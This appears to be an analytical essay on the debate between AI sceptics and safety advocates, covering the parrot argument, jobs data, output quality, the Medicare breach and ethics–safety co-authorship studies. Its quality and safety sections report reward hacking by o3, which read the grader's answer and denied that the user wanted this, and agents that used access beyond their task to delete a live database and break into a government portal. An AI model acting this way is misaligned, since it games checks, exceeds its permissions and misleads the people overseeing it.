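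Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" for claims that are rarely technically false but mislead well-read people. She criticises Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic for writing that language models do not, cannot and will not understand anything. She answers him partly by describing what Claude did for her while she was writing. It found and installed an old language model on her laptop within five minutes of a casual request. In another tab, it was modifying a video game, and it fixed a crash after finding her screenshot of the error message.

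Only some of these people belong to the safety movement. Piper has long been close to effective altruism and has long written about catastrophic AI risk. Mounk, a political scientist, says he is not deeply enmeshed in tech circles. Kagan-Kans is harder to place. He interviewed the safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, but also Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI policy writer who doubts that AI poses a strong risk to civilisation. He also interviewed Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the view that AI is just autocomplete. The charge of denial concerns only what AI can do, so a person can make it without accepting the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

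There is little evidence that denial has left the public unprepared. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), a philosophical paper about newer models, conjectures that calling models parrots might reduce demand for regulation. Kagan-Kans cites a post about autocomplete that got more than 70,000 likes, and a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, against 28% of Democratic ones. That gap could have many causes. But Alex Bores, a New York assembly member whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, said that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do and do not dismiss it.

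SE Gyges, the pseudonymous critic whom Karpf quoted on Anthropic's evaluators, makes a better version of the charge, in which denying what language models can do mostly hurts the industry critics' own causes. Chatbot-written student essays, for example, are a problem only because chatbots can write essays. Gyges adds in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the Chinese government is using language models to watch ethnic minorities, and that people who believe such a system can never work have no reason to stop another government from copying it.

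### Has the left given up its say?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on X in 2025 that "the left has completely abdicated their role in this discussion," and Kagan-Kans agrees. He thinks one reason is that the left listens to academics, who tend to be more doubtful about rapid AI progress. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expected rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, where the computing power is, leaving the more doubtful ones in universities.

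Some people on the left say much the same. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, posted on LessWrong, argues that "we're giving up a chance to shape a technology" that could remake society. Blix and Glimmer are critics of AI who see big tech allied with the far right and a jobs crisis unfolding. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they worry that calling AI a bubble or a con is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding these developments.

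Brian Merchant, a neo-Luddite sceptic, replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often succeed in blocking data centres, and that the public supported the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He thinks left-liberal criticism drove much of this, and that chief executives helped by repeatedly announcing that they will automate everyone's job. He also called Transformer an effective altruist newsletter, and suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. The left-wing outlet Aftermath noted that Aaron Bastani, the British journalist whom Kagan-Kans cited as an exception for his vision of automated communism, does not appear to support generative AI.

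Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly measuring different things, since Merchant counts laws, strikes and public opinion while Kagan-Kans judges magazines and intellectuals. Kagan-Kans had already written that left-of-centre politicians were doing better. Events since then have mostly favoured Merchant on influence. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres after its centrist governor, Kathy Hochul, worked with a progressive state senator. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence also shows that left-wing politicians are not ignoring the long-term question.

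The fight over data centres is weaker evidence for Merchant than it looks. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring, while broader views of AI stayed the same. People may oppose a local data centre without accepting the left's analysis of AI. Texas, a conservative state, had also paused permits for large data centres. There is still a partisan gap, with 53% of Kamala Harris's voters opposing a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's, in a July poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

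In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans over Merchant, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than forty left-leaning groups in California. She attributes much of the left's progress to the industry's bad behaviour, and says the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what it means to be human. She also complains that the better-funded safety groups save their harshest criticism for progressives.

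Bracy says that whether AI is overhyped doesn't matter politically, because it is already reshaping society. This seems only half right, because a movement's plans depend on what it expects AI to do. It can plan to wait if it expects a crash, but if it expects mass unemployment, it has to decide what people will live on. Bracy comes close to admitting this when she writes that nobody can build a political programme around a technology they have already dismissed as unimportant.

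### What "stochastic parrot" meant

The charge that sceptics are in denial rests mostly on the phrase "stochastic parrot", which people now use more broadly than its inventors did. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. The model was "haphazardly stitching together" forms it had seen in training. They expected such models to do well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues. A high score therefore did not count against their view, but their claims that the stitching was haphazard and that the text had no model of the world behind it could be tested.

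The underlying argument comes from an earlier paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. As Gyges explains, they defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where the intents concern something outside language. They argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning because it receives the expressions without the intents. Gyges objects that this conclusion depends entirely on the definition. Philosophers who think that meaning consists at least partly in how people use words would not accept the definition, and the training text does contain patterns of use.

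Bender and Koller made an exception for computer code that comes with unit tests, which are small checks that a program does what it should. They thought a learner given such code would have "partial grounding" and might learn what the code means. Gyges points out that AI companies now train their models on this kind of feedback, as well as on images.

### How training has changed

Developers still begin by training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Piper uses GPT-2 to show what this training produces on its own. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued with an invented story about a president who resigned. GPT-2 is a small, old model, as she admits, so the example exaggerates the contrast with a modern chatbot. But it does show that continuing a text and answering a question are different tasks.

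Next, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or from a check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Finally, companies connect the model to tools and feed the results back to it, so that it can act and use what happened to try again.

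One of Piper's readers objected that a language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts its predictions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, agrees that each call to the model still predicts the next token, but argues that people confuse how developers trained a model with what the finished system can do. After reinforcement learning, a likely token is one that tends to lead to a rewarded answer, and it may be quite different from what people usually write next.

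The later training can also add abilities. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes experiments on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. When the task was hard and the data contained few long demonstrations, models trained only to predict the next token failed on new strings. Adding reinforcement learning quickly improved them. Parity is a toy problem, so the results don't show how much of a commercial model's skill comes from each stage.

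Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the parrot claim more directly. They gave several models the rules of invented languages, which conflicted with familiar patterns of wording, but no examples of correct output. A model that relied only on surface patterns should have done badly, because those patterns often led to wrong answers. Across three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Results varied a lot between models, and familiar wording still influenced the answers. The researchers conclude that the strong version of the parrot claim is false, but say they have not shown that the models have human-like understanding.

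### The parrot claim and the results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

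This matters for the parrot argument because a program, Lean, checked the proof. Bender (2026), published in *Artificial Intelligence* five months before the proof, still suggests that people may be reading reasoning into a model's output, and asks for severe tests. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof by applying fixed rules, which leaves no room for that kind of interpretation, and there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. As a warning against hype, the same article quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, an early design for a computer, had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

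The systems also do more than rearrange old ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and sometimes much larger ones. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

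These results refute the claims that AI is useless or incompetent and that language models can only recombine their training text. They also refute N+1's prediction that progress would stall, at least for the following year. "Haphazardly" is wrong as a description of today's systems, though it may have been accurate in 2021. Doctorow's phrase "word guessing program" still describes how the program produces text, but people can learn almost nothing from it about what the program can do.

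These results do not refute Bender's claim about meaning, and probably no result could. Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026) that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. They prefer to ask what a system is good for, and who is using it to do what. Their position is consistent, but it does not reassure a translator whose job such a system can do. Harper and Doctorow are wrong to use a claim about meaning to settle a question about ability.

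Some well-known sceptics don't make that mistake. Merchant said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he would not go so far as to call AI useless, and accepted that it can write code. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, an artist and researcher says he avoids the phrase "stochastic parrots", which he has discussed publicly with Bender, because it brings "a hundred AI bros telling you it’s not how it works".

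Advances in AI leave the industry critics' case largely intact, and parts of it are now stronger. Bender cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort in building a machine-learning product is data work, much of it badly paid. She also describes translators who lost commissions and were offered lower-paid work correcting machine translations. More capable models don't raise these workers' pay. Both of the year's major proofs came from AI companies, which does not weaken the worry about concentrated power.

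AI also still makes errors in everyday use. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 grades AI-written code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* was 49.1%. Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, but most people who rely on AI have no such check. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". They warned that fluent translations can hide such mistakes from people who cannot read the original.

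## What each side says about jobs, quality and safety

People who disagree about what AI can do tend to disagree about why it causes the same harm, so they propose different remedies. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, lists the remedies each group usually proposes. Safety advocates want governments to license the most advanced models, require audits before release and coordinate safety standards internationally. Sceptics want the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to police AI products. They also want bias audits of hiring software and antitrust cases against the biggest companies. Tran's examples of sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI is useful, so her list doesn't cover sceptics who would rather not have the products at all.

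The two lists rarely contradict each other, but neither does much for someone who has lost a job.

### Jobs

Many sceptics blame the employer more than the machine. Cory Doctorow says AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you and use it anyway. Emily Bender's example of translators reduced to correcting machine output fits this account, because the software could not finish the work alone but still gave clients a reason to pay less.

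When sceptics call AI a pretext for cutting staff, they can mean two things. Managers may believe the AI works when it doesn't, in which case we would expect service to get worse after the cuts and some companies to hire people back. Or managers may have wanted to cut staff anyway and picked the excuse that sounds best to investors. In that case, we would expect layoffs to depend on the company's finances and have little to do with how good the AI is.

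Safety advocates expect AI to become so capable that employers won't need a pretext for layoffs. The October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence listed "human economic obsolescence" among its reasons. Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He has since sounded less gloomy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, notes that Amodei has also invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something once it takes less effort to produce. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%.

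Narayanan, who is sceptical of extinction risk, disagrees with both accounts overall but accepts part of each. He agrees with Amodei that the technology works and with Doctorow that it can't take over most people's jobs. He compares work to a sandwich in which the meat (the core task) is shrinking and the bun (checking and supervision) is growing. He thinks AI will do for mental work what cranes did for lifting, and calls it very useful for every knowledge worker.

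The figures available in December 2026 don't support either side very well. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That total is roughly an eighth of the 1.6 million or so people American employers laid off in September 2026, an ordinary month.

The count could be too low or too high. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which a safety advocate would say is where displacement starts. It also relies on companies' own accounts, which a sceptic would say can't be trusted.

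The monthly pattern favours the sceptic. In May, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI, about 40% of all cuts that month. In October it recorded 1,265. AI did not get worse over the summer, so these numbers can't simply measure its abilities. They may reflect a few large employers announcing cuts at once, or a change in how companies preferred to explain cuts. By the autumn, employers had attributed more of the year's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

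Andy Challenger, who works at the firm, offered another explanation in April. He said AI is replacing the money for individual jobs, whether or not it is replacing the jobs themselves. Companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026, and some of that could come out of the wage bill. People would then lose their jobs because of AI even if no AI did their work, a possibility that neither the pretext account nor the displacement account quite covers.

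Hiring gives better evidence of displacement than layoffs do. In June, Goldman used its model to estimate AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The bank sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and finds that payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly where companies use AI more. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. But Goldman also estimates that construction work exposed to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

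Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, accepts that the harm to these industries is real but thinks it hasty to blame automation alone, because evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive is still scarce. He cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, which found that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. That comparison is weak, since busy people may be more likely to use AI. But his general point is fair, because output per remaining worker should rise if machines are doing the work of the people who left.

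None of this looks like the displacement of most workers. In early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims in the United States was 195,000, the lowest on record. Richard Hanania, a political writer, says you have to try really hard to see any progress towards Amodei's forecast. His explanation, almost the reverse of Doctorow's, is that managers will keep employees even after AI can write their reports, partly to have people to boss around and share the blame with.

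But Amodei's forecast has until May 2030 to come true, and a growing economy may be a poor test of it. Goldman's economists point out that routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared in steps, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. They expect another year of little hiring and little firing before AI has a larger effect. They estimate that it could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, which would be a very large upheaval but far short of "most" workers.

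Call centres are the best single case, because chatbots do nearly the whole job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from the year before, and the most recent fall is the steepest.

The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the timing alone proves little. Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT came out, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out other causes specific to call centres, such as customers doing more for themselves online.

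The people who leave rarely move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs in these countries reach technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing is still expanding in the Philippines, where many of the world's call centres are. The industry there had about 1.9 million workers in 2025, although entry-level openings are a worry. This figure also covers information technology and other business services, so both reports can be right.

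Even a clear fall in call-centre jobs would not settle the argument between the two sides, because a company can replace its staff with a chatbot whether or not the chatbot works well. Someone would also have to measure whether customers still get their problems solved and whether the companies later hire people back.

The two sides disagree less about remedies for job losses than about the causes. Safety advocates who want to halt the development of more powerful AI argue that a halt would also delay mass unemployment, and a sceptic concerned for workers would have little reason to object. But if development continues, someone who thinks employers are using weak AI as an excuse for job cuts will want contracts like those the Hollywood writers and actors struck for in 2023, which limit how employers may use it. Those who expect AI to do nearly everything will think such contracts only delay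 the losses, and will worry more about how people will support themselves without wages.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" to share the gains from automation with the workers it displaces. The tax fits the safety advocates' forecast better than the sceptics' diagnosis, since an AI that doesn't work produces no gains to tax. Ordinary unemployment pay is a safer policy because it helps laid-off workers whichever side is right.

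### Quality

Sceptics make two kinds of complaint about quality. Capability sceptics such as Gary Marcus think language models will keep making things up because of how they work. Industry critics are angrier at the companies that sell such systems anyway, and at the flood of low-grade text and images that has followed. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors were already complaining about synthetic media in 2023. Tran connects the problem to "enshittification", Doctorow's word for how online platforms get worse as their owners squeeze more money out of them. She fears that businesses will hand judgement over to AI without anyone being accountable for the result.

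Safety researchers worry about a different kind of bad work, called reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. Developers may want a program that works, for example, but training rewards the model when its program passes a set of tests. If the model happens on a way to pass the tests without writing a working program, training rewards that too, and the model becomes more likely to do it again.

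In June 2025, METR, the organisation that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model was given the task of writing fast code. The model wrote code that searched for the answer the grading program had already calculated and submitted that answer as its own. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later also targeted their grader.

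Someone who receives a false answer may not care whether it is an error or misreporting. Either way, the work looks right but isn't, and the person finds out late or never. The two may share a cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer a confident answer they can't check to an honest "I don't know", training will encourage bluffing. A capability sceptic would call such a bluff an error, while a safety researcher might call it misreporting.

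But I would expect ordinary errors and cheating to respond differently to progress.

Mistakes that come from lack of ability should become rarer as models improve, but cheating may not, because finding a loophole in a test takes skill. More training usually reduces these mistakes, while more training against the same flawed test makes cheating worse. The same person suffers from both. The flood of low-grade content is a third problem, because a model that writes a thousand worthless articles on request has done what somebody asked.

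Some incidents are hard to classify. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database.

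A capability sceptic could say that the agent was incompetent, and a safety advocate could say that it used access nobody meant it to have. Brinsa, in an essay on a company's website, blames the people who decided what the agent could reach. All three may be right. The agent understood enough to find the key, but perhaps not enough to leave the database alone.

Sceptics would deal with bad quality by making companies liable for what their systems produce, labelling synthetic media, and keeping AI out of work where mistakes matter. Safety researchers want tests that are harder to cheat, monitoring of models as they work, and evaluators from outside the company. The two programmes address different problems, such as spam and models that cheat on tests, but they can run side by side. Both also need someone other than the seller to check the work, and Narayanan expects this checking to grow.

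The two sides have one real conflict, because safety research often makes a product easier to sell. Training on people's preferences, for example, came partly out of safety research and helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. A safety advocate may count a more reliable chatbot as progress, but an industry critic who thinks society already has too much AI has little reason to welcome it.

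### Safety and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia, and people drew different lessons from the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one government health body. It then got into a portal that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for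 tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, sees corporate negligence in the Medicare attack. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), he calls OpenAI's cybersecurity "woeful" and says Australia ought to prosecute the company and hold its officers accountable. He thinks OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University finds it a bit disingenuous for OpenAI to call its models' behaviour "misaligned",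 "because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Walsh and McKay are academics and don't speak for any sceptical movement, but industry critics and Brinsa make the same argument. Brinsa also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, put more weight on the agent's behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026) quotes a speech in which he stressed that the task was "benign" and that the agent had gone after data it had no authority to have. He thought a similar breach in Britain was likely, "if not inevitable". Narayan isn't a safety advocate either, but safety advocates read such incidents the same way. Nobody told the agent to break in, and its makers took almost two months to discover the breach.

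McKay is closer to that view than she sounds. A safety advocate would agree that developers train models to get past obstacles, and would call the result misalignment because the training produced something the developers didn't intend. She and the advocate disagree mainly about whether calling it misalignment excuses the company.

The timeline helps to separate the two readings. OpenAI knew about the breach for the four weeks between 12 August and 10 September without telling the Australians. Nothing about advanced AI explains that delay, or OpenAI's choice of a public inbox. These were human failures, and OpenAI has apologised for its response. The weeks before 12 August fit both readings, because a company that can't see what its agents are doing has lost some control of them, and may also have been careless in running so many.

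The break-in is the hardest part to judge. Walsh is right that an agent with no internet connection could not have done it. His remedy works for a laboratory test but less well for the product, because an offline agent would also have struggled to research Australian medical spending, and companies want to sell agents that can do this sort of task.

The Australian government's own inquiry supports both sides. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warns that advanced systems will probably remain hard to predict, monitor and control, and that even their developers don't know the full extent of the risks. It also finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It criticises the government's procedures for cyber incidents, which assumed a malicious attacker and did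 not suit an agent that had strayed from its task.

Prosecuting OpenAI would be difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that the relevant offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intent or knowledge. An AI agent legally has neither, so a prosecutor would have to prove them in the company, which did not direct the break-in. Stronger evidence that the agent acted on its own makes it harder to convict anyone under the existing law. A company therefore has a legal reason to prefer the safety advocates' description of events, which is roughly what Brinsa means by an alibi.

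The government's proposed rules would partly close this gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists a new regulator with "significant penalties", independent safety assessments of AI models and a duty to notify the government quickly of cyber incidents. The inquiry also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

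Rapid notification most easily addresses both readings. It punishes the silence that angered the critics, and it tells governments early when systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to report "misaligned behavior" as such and maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development. Controls during development matter because the agent in the Medicare case was an internal one. Neither Narayan's advice to AI companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", nor the pre-release audits on Tran's list would have prevented the breach.

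The two groups might both support the "failure to prevent" offence, but they would probably disagree about what counts as "reasonable steps". A critic who thinks the breach was easy to prevent will expect convictions. A safety advocate who thinks nobody yet knows how to control such agents will notice that a company could take every reasonable step, still fail, and be innocent. That advocate would want a rule against building the system at all, which the Australian proposals don't include.

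Some of the other proposals conflict. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, wants a moratorium on new data centres until Australia has proper AI regulation. The government's inquiry recommends encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, to give the country more leverage over them. It also recommends exploring staff exchanges with those companies. Dave Karpf's objection to evaluators who hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate also applies to these exchanges. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government will find enough capable people to do the testing.

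| | Jobs | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause, according to sceptics** | Employers believe the sales pitch or want an excuse for cuts | Companies sell unreliable systems, and generated content is cheap | Companies are careless and blame the machine |
| **Cause, according to safety advocates** | AI is becoming able to do most work | Training rewards models for passing flawed checks | Developers can't reliably control capable agents |
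| **Sceptics' remedies** | Limits on how employers use AI | Liability, labels and fewer uses | Prosecution and penalties |
| **Safety advocates' remedies** | Slower development or a halt | Better tests, monitoring and outside evaluators | Licences, audits and limits on development |
| **Do the remedies conflict?** | Little, unless development continues and money is short | Somewhat, since safer products sell better | Little on reporting and testing, more on whether reasonable care is enough |

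## How often AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together or engage with each other

Counting how often AI sceptics and AI safety advocates work together would be difficult, because many of them never publish research. Two teams have instead counted how often AI ethics researchers work with AI safety researchers. AI ethics researchers only partly represent the sceptics. The field includes many industry critics, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues published "Stochastic Parrots" at one of its main conferences. But the novelists, journalists and teachers on Benjamin Riley's list of sceptics rarely write conference papers, and many ethics researchers aren't sceptics, such as those who design fairer hiring algorithms and presumably want employers to use them.

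AI safety research is also an imperfect proxy for the views of safety advocates, because it includes work on stopping chatbots from giving harmful answers, which a researcher can do without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To build the network of authors, they dropped everyone with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had written a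 paper together.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose a network has ten links. Five join safety researchers to each other, three join ethics researchers to each other, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links stay inside a group, so homophily is 80%.

Some links would stay within a group by chance, so that figure alone doesn't show near-total separation. Each link has two ends, and safety researchers hold 12 of the 20 ends in this network while ethics researchers hold 8. If the ends paired up at random, both would belong to safety researchers about 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and to ethics researchers about 16% (0.4 × 0.4), giving a homophily of roughly 52%.

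Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% in the real network. By the same arithmetic, random pairing would give about 51%. They also shuffled the authors' labels and rewired the links at random, a thousand times each, and almost never got a figure as high as the real one. Researchers in this network clearly tend to write with people from their own field.

Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall homophily figure, 83.1%, is higher than both because links between the two fields count only once in the overall total but are included in each group's total.

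The toy network shows how the overall figure can be higher than the figure for either group. Its safety researchers take part in seven links, five of them (71%) with each other. Its ethics researchers take part in five links, three of them (60%) with each other. The overall figure is 80% because each cross-field link counts against both groups but only once in the total. The real percentages fit the same pattern, and they imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each.

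That leaves no links for a third group, the authors Roytburg and Miller label "mixed" because their papers contain both safety and ethics terms. This group makes up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%. To get 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. They don't say which, even in the version they published in 2026.

The 83.1% figure doesn't support the statement that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one field. If it excludes authors who work on both ethics and safety, it describes only the half of the network who have kept to one field, and omits the people most likely to connect the two. If it instead assigns each of these mixed authors to one side, many of the links counted as safety with safety involve somebody who also works on ethics.

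The threshold for the mixed label is low. A paper full of safety terms counts as mixed if it contains a single ethics term, and an author counts as mixed with one paper of each kind. Some of the terms are also very broad, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list and "transparency" and "copyright" on the ethics list. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the labels on the remaining ones still came from the keywords.

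So 51% probably overstates how many people seriously work in both fields, and only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. Still, about half of the people who keep publishing on these subjects have at least used the vocabulary of both, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% were on 58.0%.

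Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two fields depend on a handful of brokers. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. A few very prolific people would connect almost any two halves of this network, so their importance is little evidence of a rift between safety and ethics in particular.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 5% of those who remained fell to 50.8% in the real network and to 47.5% in the random ones, which had shuffled labels. The real network held up slightly better on this measure, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as far more fragile.

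Their figures for distance are better evidence of separation, although the gap is small. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected even less often, at 15.0%. By seven links, the cross-field pairs were one percentage point behind the average for pairs within a field, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

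### Four modes of engagement

Co-authorship is an incomplete measure of engagement, because researchers can write together without discussing their differences or argue for years without sharing a paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore examined how researchers in each field write about the other. They released the study in March 2026 and substantially revised it in October to a version that covers 3,555 papers.

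A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it combines both fields' concerns in a single framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low on the two scales.

- **Disengagement** (both scores low): the paper does neither.
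- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper presents the concerns of both fields but doesn't deal with their disagreements.
- **Critical bridging** (both high): the paper discusses the disagreements and looks for work the fields can do together.
- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper discusses the other field mainly to reject it.

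| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

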